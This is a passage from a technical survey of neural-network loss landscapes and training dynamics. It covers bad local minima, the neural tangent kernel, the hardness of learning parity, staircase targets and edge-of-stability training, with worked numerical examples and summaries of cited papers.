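r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃ = 0, r₂ + 2r₃ = 0 and r₃ = 0

The last equation gives r₃ = 0, the second then gives r₂ = 0, and the first gives r₁ = 0. The output weights that achieve this are 1, −2 and 3.

Now suppose all three neurons compute max(0, x). Every column of F is (1, 2, 3), so F has rank 1 and the three equations reduce to one, r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃ = 0. If the output weights add up to 0.5, the network outputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The errors are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which satisfy the equation, and the loss is 0.75.

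This is a bad local minimum of the whole network, including the hidden weights and biases. All three neurons are active on all three examples and stay active after any small change to the weights and biases, so the network still fits the examples with a straight line. The line 0.5x is already the best straight-line fit, so no small change lowers the loss. Adding more neurons that are active on every example does not help, because a sum of straight lines is still a straight line.

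With a ReLU, F has rank at most 2 throughout the region where every neuron is active on every example, so settings where F loses rank are not exceptional. With a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a layer of N or more neurons gives F rank N at almost every setting. But this doesn't rule out a local minimum where F has lower rank, because critical points are themselves exceptional settings and training moves towards them.

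### Connected sublevel sets

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves a weaker statement about deep networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. A sublevel set consists of all parameter settings with a loss below some chosen value, and it is connected if one can move between any two of its points without leaving it. According to Huang and Deng's summary, every sublevel set is connected and unbounded if the network is sufficiently overparameterised. All the global minima then belong to one connected region.

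The proof in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) first moves the network's parameters to a point where a hidden layer's feature matrix has full rank. A lemma restated in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that this is possible for a layer with at least N neurons, where N is the number of training examples. If all the inputs differ, a continuous path leads to parameters that give the feature matrix rank N, and the layer's contribution to the next layer stays the same along the path.

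The bad minimum in the ReLU example has such a path. The output weights can first shift to 0.5, 0 and 0 without changing the network's output, because the neurons are identical. The second and third neurons then have no effect on the output, so their biases can move to −1 and −2. The loss stays at 0.75 throughout these changes, but F is now the rank-3 matrix from before. Increasing the third output weight immediately lowers the loss, and a further path leads down to zero.

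So a bad local minimum can exist without a bad valley, which is a region that one can leave only by increasing the loss. Gradient descent would still stay at the start of this path, because every slope there is zero. The theorem also doesn't establish how long or winding the paths are, and the low-loss paths that researchers find between trained networks need separate evidence.

### Networks so wide that their features barely change

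Proving that gradient descent itself succeeds requires following F during training. A quantitative version of the short proof shows why. If s is the smallest eigenvalue of FFᵀ, the loss is at most the squared length of the gradient with respect to the output weights, divided by 2s. In the rank-3 example s is about 0.1, so a gradient of length 0.01 guarantees a loss below about 0.0005. As F approaches a setting where it loses rank, s approaches zero and the guarantee becomes useless.

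The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, extends this reasoning to all the parameters. It is an N × N matrix K. The entry for two examples is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on each example with respect to the parameters. It measures how strongly a gradient step that corrects one example changes the output on the other. For squared error and very small steps, the vector of errors r changes at the rate −Kr. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some positive number κ, the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2κt), where t is the training time.

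In a very wide network K hardly changes, so it is enough to check its smallest eigenvalue at the start. Suppose the output is the sum of m neurons' contributions divided by √m, with all weights starting at around 1. Changing one weight by a small amount changes the output by roughly that amount divided by √m. To move the output by 1, gradient descent can therefore change each of the m weights by only about 1/√m, since m changes of this size have a combined effect of

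m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1

With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01, and with a million by about 0.001. Each neuron's response to an input changes by a similarly small amount, so the features stay close to their random starting values and training mostly adjusts how the network combines them. Huang and Deng compare this to regression with a fixed kernel and call the regime "lazy".

The early proofs require extremely wide networks. Du and colleagues (2018) proved convergence for networks with one hidden layer whose width is proportional to the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is 10¹⁸ neurons, ignoring constant factors. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved convergence for deep networks, with a width that grows with depth and as a high power of the number of examples. Later proofs require much smaller widths.

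Convergence proofs for the lazy regime establish that gradient descent reaches zero training loss with nonlinear networks, which none of the landscape theorems do. But they rely on conditions that prevent the network from learning new features. The network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 by placing them on a circle must have trained outside this regime, because its useful features emerged during training. These proofs therefore can't support the claim that data shapes a network's internal structure, even where they explain low loss.

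### Bad minima at any width

The straight-line minimum is not limited to three examples. In *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved that one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU-like activation functions have infinitely many bad local minima for almost all practical datasets. They also constructed bad minima for other activation functions, including the sigmoid. In their view, only deep linear networks have no bad local minima.

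Bad local minima can occur even with smooth activation functions, which have no exactly flat or straight pieces. An older construction gives exponentially many bad minima for a single sigmoid neuron, but a single neuron leaves training few ways to escape them. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) points out that a convincing counterexample has to combine smooth activations with arbitrary width, which earlier work had almost never done.

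That paper supplies one, which *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) states as follows. For any three or more different numbers used as inputs to a sigmoid network of any width, there are desired outputs for which the loss has a bad local minimum. The short proof rules out bad local minima where F has rank N, so these minima must occur where the rank is below N and the proof does not apply.

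A more general theorem covers deep networks of any width and a large class of smooth activations. It applies only when the number of examples exceeds a threshold that grows with the square of the number of inputs. For images of 28 × 28 pixels (784 inputs), the threshold is several hundred thousand examples. In the proof, the mathematician also chooses the desired outputs, which makes the theorem weaker than the result of Yun and colleagues for ReLU networks. In 2020, it was an open question whether adjusting the outputs, for instance by slightly smoothing the labels, could remove the bad minima.

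### How often training gets stuck

A bad minimum matters little if training never reaches it. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, searched for bad minima in a setting that ought to be easy. A teacher network generates the desired outputs by summing the outputs of k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. A student network of the same form and size has to match the teacher on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. A perfect solution exists, and the loss is an average over all possible inputs, so data is unlimited.

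Safran and Shamir proved with computer assistance that bad local minima can still occur when k is between 6 and 20. With many inputs, nearly all teachers of these sizes produce bad minima, even if the teachers' weight vectors are not exactly perpendicular. In experiments, training was likely to end in a bad minimum, and more likely for larger networks. Adding a few extra neurons to the student made such failures much rarer.

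In this setting, the failure rate rises as teacher and student grow together, which is a problem for any general claim that larger networks have fewer bad local minima. Failures become less common when the student is larger than the task requires.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out what these minima look like and how the extra neurons affect them. They were dissatisfied with guarantees for infinitely wide networks, even those that allow features to change, because such guarantees give little idea of how wide a real network has to be. Their method replaces the individual weights with two tables of overlaps, one between pairs of student neurons and one between student and teacher neurons. The equations for these overlaps are exact and do not depend on the number of inputs.

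The minima fall into families according to how many student neurons point against the teacher neurons they should match. The other student neurons adjust to offset the error, and this compensation holds the misdirected ones in place. As a result, final losses cluster at separate levels. Huang and colleagues followed 10,000 random starts with a 17-neuron teacher and students of three sizes:

| Misdirected neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
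|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

About a fifth of the runs with 18 neurons fall outside these categories. Huang and colleagues write that one extra neuron brings nearly all runs to zero loss, but they count 59%, and only the figure for two extra neurons fits that description. Even that figure is uncertain, because their separate comparison of training methods gives 77.5% for ordinary gradient descent with 19 neurons, and 99.48% when training also adjusts the output weights. The direction of the effect is clear in both sets of results, but I would not rely on its exact size.

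Adding one neuron eliminates the family of minima with a single misdirected neuron, but families with two or more persist. Some of the surviving minima are new, meaning that adding an idle neuron to a minimum of the smaller network cannot produce them. Huang and colleagues also took bad minima of the 17-neuron kind, added a neuron and disturbed the weights slightly. The network moved away from the minimum, whereas it returned when disturbed without the extra neuron.

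### Splitting a neuron

Copying an existing neuron is the easiest way to see why an extra neuron can make it possible to escape a local minimum. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analyse this for smooth activation functions and squared error. They split a neuron with output weight v into two neurons that keep its input weights and have output weights λv and (1 − λ)v. The network computes the same function for every λ, including values below 0 and above 1. If the original setting was a critical point, so is every setting on the line traced by varying λ. They call the resulting set a stationary plateau.

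To find out whether a point on the plateau is a minimum, we can pull the two copies apart. Move the input weights of the first copy by (1 − λ)d and those of the second by −λd, where d is any small vector. The two first-order effects on the output cancel, and the leading change in the loss is

½ λ(1 − λ) dᵀHd

Ding and colleagues call H the inner Hessian. It is the part of the loss's curvature with respect to the original neuron's input weights that comes from the activation function's curvature.

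Suppose the original point was a local minimum with a loss above zero. If H curves upwards in every direction, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are minima, and all other points on the plateau are saddles. If H curves downwards in every direction, the minima are at λ below 0 or above 1. If H curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, then for any λ other than 0 or 1 some choice of d lowers the loss. Ding and colleagues prove that in this case every point on the plateau is a saddle, including those at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

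They also prove that splitting a neuron at a saddle produces only saddles. Splitting can therefore turn a bad local minimum into a plateau with points from which the loss can decrease, but it can't turn a saddle into a local minimum. Splitting doesn't help at a local minimum if small changes to the neuron's input weights don't affect its output, because every point on the resulting plateau is still a minimum. Similarly, adding inactive ReLUs doesn't help a network whose other ReLUs are all inactive.

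Splitting accounts for only some of the critical points in a wider network, and it does not account for the new minima that Huang and colleagues found. Even where a plateau has an exit, training may be slow to leave, because the plateau is flat along its whole length and the downward curvature next to it may be slight.

### Which results reach practical sizes

The theorems for deep linear networks hold at any width and depth, but they don't directly apply to practical networks, which have nonlinear activation functions and usually a different loss. Kawaguchi's theorem covers squared error, while language models are trained with cross-entropy.

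The short proof and the connectivity lemma require a layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, such a layer is large but possible to build. For language models it is impractical. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which counts as an example because the model has to predict it, and its widest hidden layers have about 49,000 neurons. The early convergence proofs for the lazy regime apply to networks even less like the ones people train.

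The negative theorems apply to networks of ordinary width. Yun and colleagues' result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer on nearly any real dataset, and the theorem for smooth activations also covers deep networks, although with specially chosen outputs. But these theorems prove only that bad minima exist, not how likely a network of ordinary width, trained on ordinary data, is to end in one. The failure rates come from networks with fewer than about 20 neurons and artificial inputs.

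## Why are some functions out of reach even when the landscape has no bad minima?

Training can fail on a target that the network could represent perfectly, even if the loss landscape has no bad local minima. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of n bits, and the desired output depends on a hidden subset of the n positions. The output is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. The learner is given the form of this rule but has to find the subset from examples.

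A small network can compute any parity. If the subset has three bits and s of them are ones, then

max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each further bit takes one more ReLU. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, describe a similar construction for outputs of −1 and +1, which needs one more neuron than there are bits in the subset.

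The examples also contain enough information to identify the unknown subset. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2 for the subset, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it quickly. Forty random examples are enough more than 99.9% of the time when n = 30.

Gradient descent does much worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute parities of randomly chosen subsets of n input bits. Each network had a hidden layer of 10n ReLUs, which is wide enough to compute every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

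### Why the gradient barely depends on the subset

Let f be the network's output and h the desired output, now written as −1 or +1. For half the squared error, the slope with respect to a weight w is

average of f·(∂f/∂w) − average of h·(∂f/∂w)

Only the second average depends on the target. It measures the correlation between the target and the network's sensitivity to the weight, ∂f/∂w, which is a function of the input.

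There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. A single function can't correlate strongly with many targets that are uncorrelated with one another. More precisely, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most its own average square. Adding this up over all the weights, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the gradient differs from a value common to all subsets by a squared distance that averages at most

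G²/2ⁿ

Here G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights.

For n = 30 there are 1,073,741,824 subsets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the subset typically has a length of at most G/32,768. SGD's estimate of the gradient also contains sampling noise. Averaging over m examples leaves an error of roughly G/√m, which shrinks to G/32,768 only when m is about a billion, the same as the number of possible inputs.

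The number of candidate subsets matters more than the number of input bits. If the subset is known to contain exactly three of the 30 bits, only 4,060 candidates remain, and the signal is far stronger.

### Statistical queries, precision and batch size

Michael Kearns had proved a more general result in 1998 about statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. They can only query the average of some quantity over all the data, and the answer may contain a small error. Kearns proved that any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn some parity, and that exponentially small errors can be enough to cause this. Gaussian elimination is not subject to this limit because it uses each example exactly.

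A gradient over all the data is an average, so the theorem applies to full-batch gradient descent if its gradients contain errors of this kind. SGD is less clear, because a small batch reveals something about individual examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out where the boundary lies. They assume that the computer rounds each slope, a number between −1 and 1, to a multiple of some precision ρ:

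- If the batch size grows faster than log(n)/ρ², SGD can learn nothing that statistical queries can't.
- If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable model can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples.

One example changes the average slope over a batch of b examples by about 1/b, so slopes recorded more precisely than 1/b can reveal that example. The sampling error of the average is larger, about 1/√b. When slopes are rounded more coarsely than 1/√b, the batch gives practically the same answer as the whole population.

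When ρ = 1/1,024, the first condition requires batches in the millions, and the second requires batches of fewer than 128 examples. Many real training runs use batch sizes between these, where neither result applies.

Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), had already shown that SGD with one example per step can learn any class of functions that some efficient algorithm can learn, given a suitably constructed network of moderate size. The initial weights turn the network into a kind of computer. Some parts carry out calculations and stay unchanged, while others serve as memory, where each SGD step stores information about the current example. To learn parities, the network can run Gaussian elimination. The construction still works with a little noise in the weights, but it fails if each step averages over a large enough batch, because the details of individual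 examples then cancel out.

So gradient descent can learn parity in this construction. But the initial weights contain a complete learning algorithm, and Abbe and Sandon see no practical reason to train networks this way. The result doesn't support the idea that data and loss alone shape an ordinary network into something efficient.

Kearns's theorem also leaves open whether a particular parity, such as the parity of all n bits, is hard, because it proves only that every algorithm fails on some parity. Shoshani and Shamir proved that fixed parities are hard for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and random Gaussian starting weights, trained using a loss that rewards correlation with the target and random noise added to each gradient step. For any fixed parity, the number of steps needed to make noticeable progress grows exponentially with the number of bits it depends on.

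Their guarantee applies only to large subsets. For a run of 10,000 steps, the subset must have at least 166 bits, but the networks in the 2017 experiment already failed at about 30 bits.

### A benign landscape that contains parity

If bad local minima caused these failures, a model without them should learn parity easily. Deep linear networks can't be used to test this because they can't represent parity. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies tree tensor networks, which can represent it.

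A tree tensor network passes short lists of numbers up a tree. Each node multiplies entries from its incoming lists, and a table of trainable weights sets how much each product contributes to each entry of the outgoing list. A node's output is linear in each incoming list separately, but not in all of them together. If every node has only one incoming list, the tree is a chain and the model is a deep linear network.

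Suppose the network has to compute "(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)". It represents 0 by the list (1, 0) and 1 by (0, 1). If a node receives (p₀, p₁) and (q₀, q₁), suitable weights make it return

AND: (p₀q₀ + p₀q₁ + p₁q₀, p₁q₁)

OR: (p₀q₀, p₀q₁ + p₁q₀ + p₁q₁)

For the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 0, the first AND node returns (0, 1) and the second returns (1, 0). The OR node combines these into (0, 1), which means 1. Each node has eight weights, one for each combination of a product and an output entry, so the three nodes have 24 in total. Training can set them to any real numbers.

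The same tree computes the parity of the four bits if every node takes the "exclusive or" of its inputs by returning (p₀q₀ + p₁q₁, p₀q₁ + p₁q₀). Larger trees can compute every parity, so by Kearns's theorem this class of models contains targets that are hard for gradient descent.

Yet Furman and colleagues prove that if the network can represent a target exactly, every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point has zero loss. A minimum-norm point has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the settings that compute the same function. In the two-weight network, a = b = 1 is a minimum-norm point, but a = 10 and b = 0.1 is not.

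This condition is less restrictive than it looks. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps stays in the set of minimum-norm points if it starts there. In the two-weight network, this is because a² − b² stays constant during training. Weight decay also pulls the weights towards this set exponentially fast.

But the theorem is false without it. Furman and colleagues give an example in which the target is a sum of three terms and the network has learned two of them. Leftover weights at the central node connect the unused third slot to the other two, although they don't affect the output yet. Any small step towards adding the third term also produces unwanted combinations, which raise the loss more than the new term lowers it, so the network is at a bad local minimum. Removing the leftover weights would leave the output unchanged and reduce the sum of squares from 14 to 8. Even this minimum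 is not in a bad valley, because the network can remove those weights before adding the third term.

A second theorem describes the critical points that aren't global minima. At each of them, some node's table is rank-deficient, so it doesn't make independent use of all the entries on one of the node's connections. A smaller network could therefore compute the same function. The same is true of the saddles of deep linear networks.

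The proof uses this spare capacity to find a path that lowers the loss. At a minimum-norm point, an unused direction on a connection is unused by the nodes at both ends. Suppose N connected nodes have such directions on the connections between them. Changing only some of these nodes by a small amount t does not affect the output, because their unchanged neighbours do not use the new signal. Changing all N together changes the output by an amount proportional to tᴺ, and one can choose the change so that it reduces the error. A path that lowers the loss therefore always exists, but it is almost flat at the start if N is large.

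### The saddle in the parity landscape

Furman and colleagues examine one saddle for the parity of all n bits, where n is a power of two. The network is a balanced binary tree in which every weight is ½. They describe it as having "halfway" learned the target, although it outputs (½, ½), an even bet between the two answers, for every input.

To leave this point, the network has to change many nodes at once. Each of the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree reads two bits, and with equal weights it ignores both. If even one of these nodes stays as it is, the network has no information about those two bits, and the rest of the string leaves odd and even equally likely. The top node also has to change, since it otherwise gives both answers the same weight. The loss can therefore fall only through a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes, so near the saddle it falls by at most a constant times

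(distance from the saddle)^(n/2 + 1)

Furman and colleagues call this a saddle of order at least n/2. For 32 bits the exponent is 17, so halving the distance divides the largest possible improvement by 131,072, compared with about four at an ordinary saddle. They suspect the true order is n − 2, which agrees with their numerical checks for 4 and 8 bits.

Such flatness can make training extremely slow. If the loss falls by sᵏ at a distance s from a saddle, gradient descent with tiny steps moves away at speed ksᵏ⁻¹. Going from s = 0.1 to s = 1 takes about 1.15 units of time when k = 2, and about 4 × 10¹² when k = 17. Noise in SGD can help by pushing the weights further from the saddle, but it has to push many of them in a coordinated way.

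This makes degenerate saddles a plausible cause of slow learning, but Furman and colleagues don't prove that these saddles make training fail on parity. Their result concerns a single point, which ordinary training runs may never come near. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought the failures in their own experiments had little to do with local minima or saddle points, and their bound on the gradient applies at every setting of the weights. The saddle may therefore make the weak signal easy to see without causing it.

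The theorem about local minima is narrower than its title might suggest. It applies to the population loss, an average over all possible inputs, whereas real training uses a sample. It also requires squared error and a target that the network can represent exactly. If the network can't represent the target, bad local minima can occur even in a tree with one central node and three leaves. They can also occur if the connections form a ring.

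The model also differs from a standard neural network. It has no activation functions, and each input enters the tree only once, while an ordinary network feeds the same input to many neurons. Furman and colleagues checked both main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so the results are probably sound. But the theorems show only that one class of models can have both a benign landscape and hard targets.

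The guarantee about local minima is the same for parity as for the AND/OR formula, so it can't explain why training would learn one target more easily than another.

### Targets that can be learned in stages

The difference between easy and hard targets seems to depend on whether a partial solution already lowers the loss. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, make this precise for targets that depend on only a few of n independent inputs. With inputs of −1 and +1, multiplying variables together gives their parity, and every target is a sum of such products. Two examples are

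z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both depend on the same four variables, but the network doesn't know in advance which of the n inputs these are.

The first target is a staircase function. Its term z₁ correlates with a single input, so the network can pick out that input almost immediately. Once the network responds strongly to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and the remaining terms do the same for z₃ and z₄.

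The second target offers no such start. In a network with random weights of about 1/√n, the slope for one of the four relevant inputs is roughly proportional to the product of the weights on the other three. With n = 100, each weight is about 0.1, so the slope is about 0.001. In the staircase, the corresponding slope for z₁ does not shrink as n grows.

Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the leap, which is the largest number of new variables that any term of the target introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that SGD, using a new example at each step, takes about n steps to learn a target with leap k if k is 1 or 2, and about nᵏ⁻¹ steps if k is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors.

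| Target | Leap | Growth in steps | Value for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | n | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | n | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | n³ | 1,000,000 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it can be used to compare the targets but not to predict training times. Adding the single term z₁z₂ to the hardest target makes it about as easy to learn as the full staircase.

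The AND/OR formula has leap 1. Its expansion as a sum of products contains each of its four variables as a separate term, because each bit on its own makes the answer "1" more or less likely. The parity of the same four bits has leap 4, although the same three-node tree computes both.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons and 100 inputs on a sum of four products, containing 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. Each product included all the variables of the one before. The error stayed level for long periods and dropped as the network learned each new group of variables. They interpret the level periods as time spent near successive saddles. By their formula, learning the product of 14 variables on its own would take around 10²⁶ steps. Including the shorter products reduces the largest leap to 5 new variables, and the number of steps to around 10⁸.

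Only part of this theory has been proved. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) proves that, in an idealised model of very wide two-layer networks, a leap of 1 is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to n. It is also sufficient, with rare exceptions that include some highly symmetric targets. For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues prove a version of their conjecture for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, in two-layer networks trained one layer at a time.

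Learning in stages also requires a network whose features change during training. According to *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), about n examples can be enough for a two-layer network to learn a staircase target that depends on k inputs, while linear methods with fixed features need about nᵏ. Very wide networks in the lazy regime behave much like these linear methods, so the convergence proofs for them don't cover this advantage.

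Intermediate signals also helped in an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Each input was a set of images of lines that sloped up or down, and the desired output was the parity of the slopes. Networks trained only on the final answer learned slowly, and with enough images per input they made no progress. Training went much faster when the loss also rewarded the correct slope for each image.

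Real data may supply such signals without anyone adding them. Edges and textures in a photograph help a little with recognising an object, and short phrases help a model predict the next word before it can follow a whole argument. It is therefore plausible that ordinary targets resemble staircases, but the theorems don't establish this because they assume independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels and words depend strongly on one another.

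Parity also shows that simplicity doesn't fully explain which functions training finds. Parity is hard for gradient descent to learn even though it has a very short program, which the program-synthesis hypothesis might suggest training should find. The pieces of that program are useless until nearly all of them are in place, whereas gradient descent needs partial progress towards a program to lower the loss on the data. A landscape without bad local minima doesn't guarantee this, so the structure of the data must explain part of why training succeeds.

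## Where does training actually stop?

A theorem about local minima describes where training stops only if training stops at a local minimum. Measurements on large networks suggest that it usually doesn't, and that where it stops depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of the run.

### The loss along a straight line

A simple way to look for obstacles is to calculate the loss at points along the straight line from a trained network's starting weights to its final ones. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, did this for seven models that performed well on standard tasks. The loss fell smoothly along most of the lines. An image classifier had a low, wide barrier near its starting point, and a generative model had a minimum with high loss on the line, although training went around it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded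 that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

This evidence is weaker than it looks because SGD does not follow the straight line. In the two-weight network, the line from (0.5, 1) to the solution (−1, −1) crosses a hump where the loss rises from 0.125 to 0.52, even though the landscape has no bad local minima. A line without a hump also does not show whether there are traps elsewhere.

Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that making the weights move further from their starting values could produce humps in the loss along the straight line between the starting and final weights. Larger learning rates moved the weights further, as did Adam, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over the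 current batch, had a similar effect. The networks with humps still trained without much difficulty.

Lucas and colleagues also drew lines to a trained network's final weights from random starting points unrelated to its training. When the loss fell steadily along the line from the real starting point, it also did so from the unrelated ones. The steady fall therefore seems to reflect the region around the solution more than the route training took. They also prove that, for squared error, the loss falls all the way along the line if the network's outputs change direction by less than 90° in total.

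### Curvature in large networks

The Hessian shows more of the landscape than a single line does, but for a network with ten million parameters it has 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector doesn't require storing it, so Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used products with random vectors to estimate the distribution of all its eigenvalues. Most of their networks were image classifiers with at least ten million parameters.

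At the start of training, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum. They disappeared within the first 1% of the steps, and the spectrum's overall shape then stayed much the same. Almost all the eigenvalues were close to zero, and networks without batch normalisation also had a few large positive ones. Earlier studies of small classifiers found about one fewer large eigenvalue than classes, so a network that distinguishes ten kinds of object would have about nine steep directions.

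Huang and Deng attribute many of the near-zero eigenvalues to symmetries, such as the rescaling that turns the minima of the two-weight network into a curve. It is hard to tell whether a trained network is at a minimum, because that depends on the signs of millions of near-zero eigenvalues. The few large eigenvalues are easier to measure, and they limit the learning rate.

### The edge of stability

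As the two-weight network showed, gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate η. Each step multiplies a small error by 1 − η × sharpness. For the error to shrink, this factor has to stay above −1, so the sharpness has to be below 2/η.

With η = 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4. The two-weight network's solution at (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2, which gives a factor of 0, so a small error almost vanishes in one step. At (3, 1/3), the sharpness is about 9.1 and the factor is about −3.6, so gradient descent can't settle there.

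Sharpness changes during training, which complicates the traditional advice to choose a learning rate small enough to keep it below the limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

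In one experiment, a small image classifier was trained with η = 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The run then recovered, although a quadratic approximation of the loss predicts that the swings will keep growing. The loss went on falling over long stretches while the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit, a regime called the edge of stability.

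The limit holds the sharpness down throughout. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate mid-run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started to climb again. The learning rate had kept the sharpness at about 200, even though the landscape had sharper regions.

When a 19-layer image classifier called VGG was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from about 6 to a peak of 2,228. Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,600 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps, although the limit was then only 12.5. The fast run must have taken a different path through the loss landscape, even though the data, loss function and architecture were the same.

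Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it happens only if the sharpness starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise.

### Why the swings do not keep growing

The two-weight network shows how oscillation can lower the sharpness. If r = 1 − ab is the error before a step, the step multiplies a² − b² by exactly

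1 − η²r²

With tiny steps this factor is almost 1, but with larger steps and a large error it brings a² and b² closer together. On the curve ab = 1, the sharpness a² + b² is lowest where a² and b² are equal.

A run with η = 0.5 starts at (2.5, 0.41), next to a solution with a sharpness of 6.4. The error goes from −0.025 to 0.055, −0.121 and 0.267, and by the sixth step the loss has risen from 0.0003 to 2.1. One step later, a² − b² has dropped from its initial 6.1 to −0.2. The swings then die down, and the run settles close to (−1, −1), where the sharpness is 2. A run that starts at (3, 0.34) diverges because the sharpness there is too high. Its error soon exceeds 2.83 in size, which makes the factor multiplying a² − b² at each step fall below −1.

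The first run ends well below the limit of 4. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that such gaps are common in matrix factorisation problems, which include training the two-weight network, whereas deep networks tend to end just below 2/η.

A similar mechanism works in deep networks. Suppose the weights are swinging around an average position, and at some moment they are a distance x away from it along the steepest direction u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

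∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

with ∇L, S and ∇S taken at the average position. The middle term changes sign with every swing, so its effects cancel out. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and each step along the negative gradient therefore also pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The larger the swings, the stronger the push, until the sharpness drops below 2/η and the swings shrink.

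Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this to predict the long-term path of training without following each swing. Their central flow is a smooth curve that represents the average position. When one direction is unstable, it obeys

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². Its value follows from the observation that S stays at 2/η, since only one value makes the push towards lower sharpness cancel progressive sharpening exactly:

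σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The resulting curve follows the loss gradient downhill, without the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. The loss falls steadily along this curve, even while the loss of the real training run jumps up and down.

The derivation is informal, but its predictions were accurate on a variety of networks. In one test on an image-recognition network, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved further and further from the path it would have taken with infinitely small steps. The theory assumes progressive sharpening and covers only full-batch training. A later analysis, *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), derives the limit 2/η by comparing consecutive steps of gradient descent.

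### Small batches and language models

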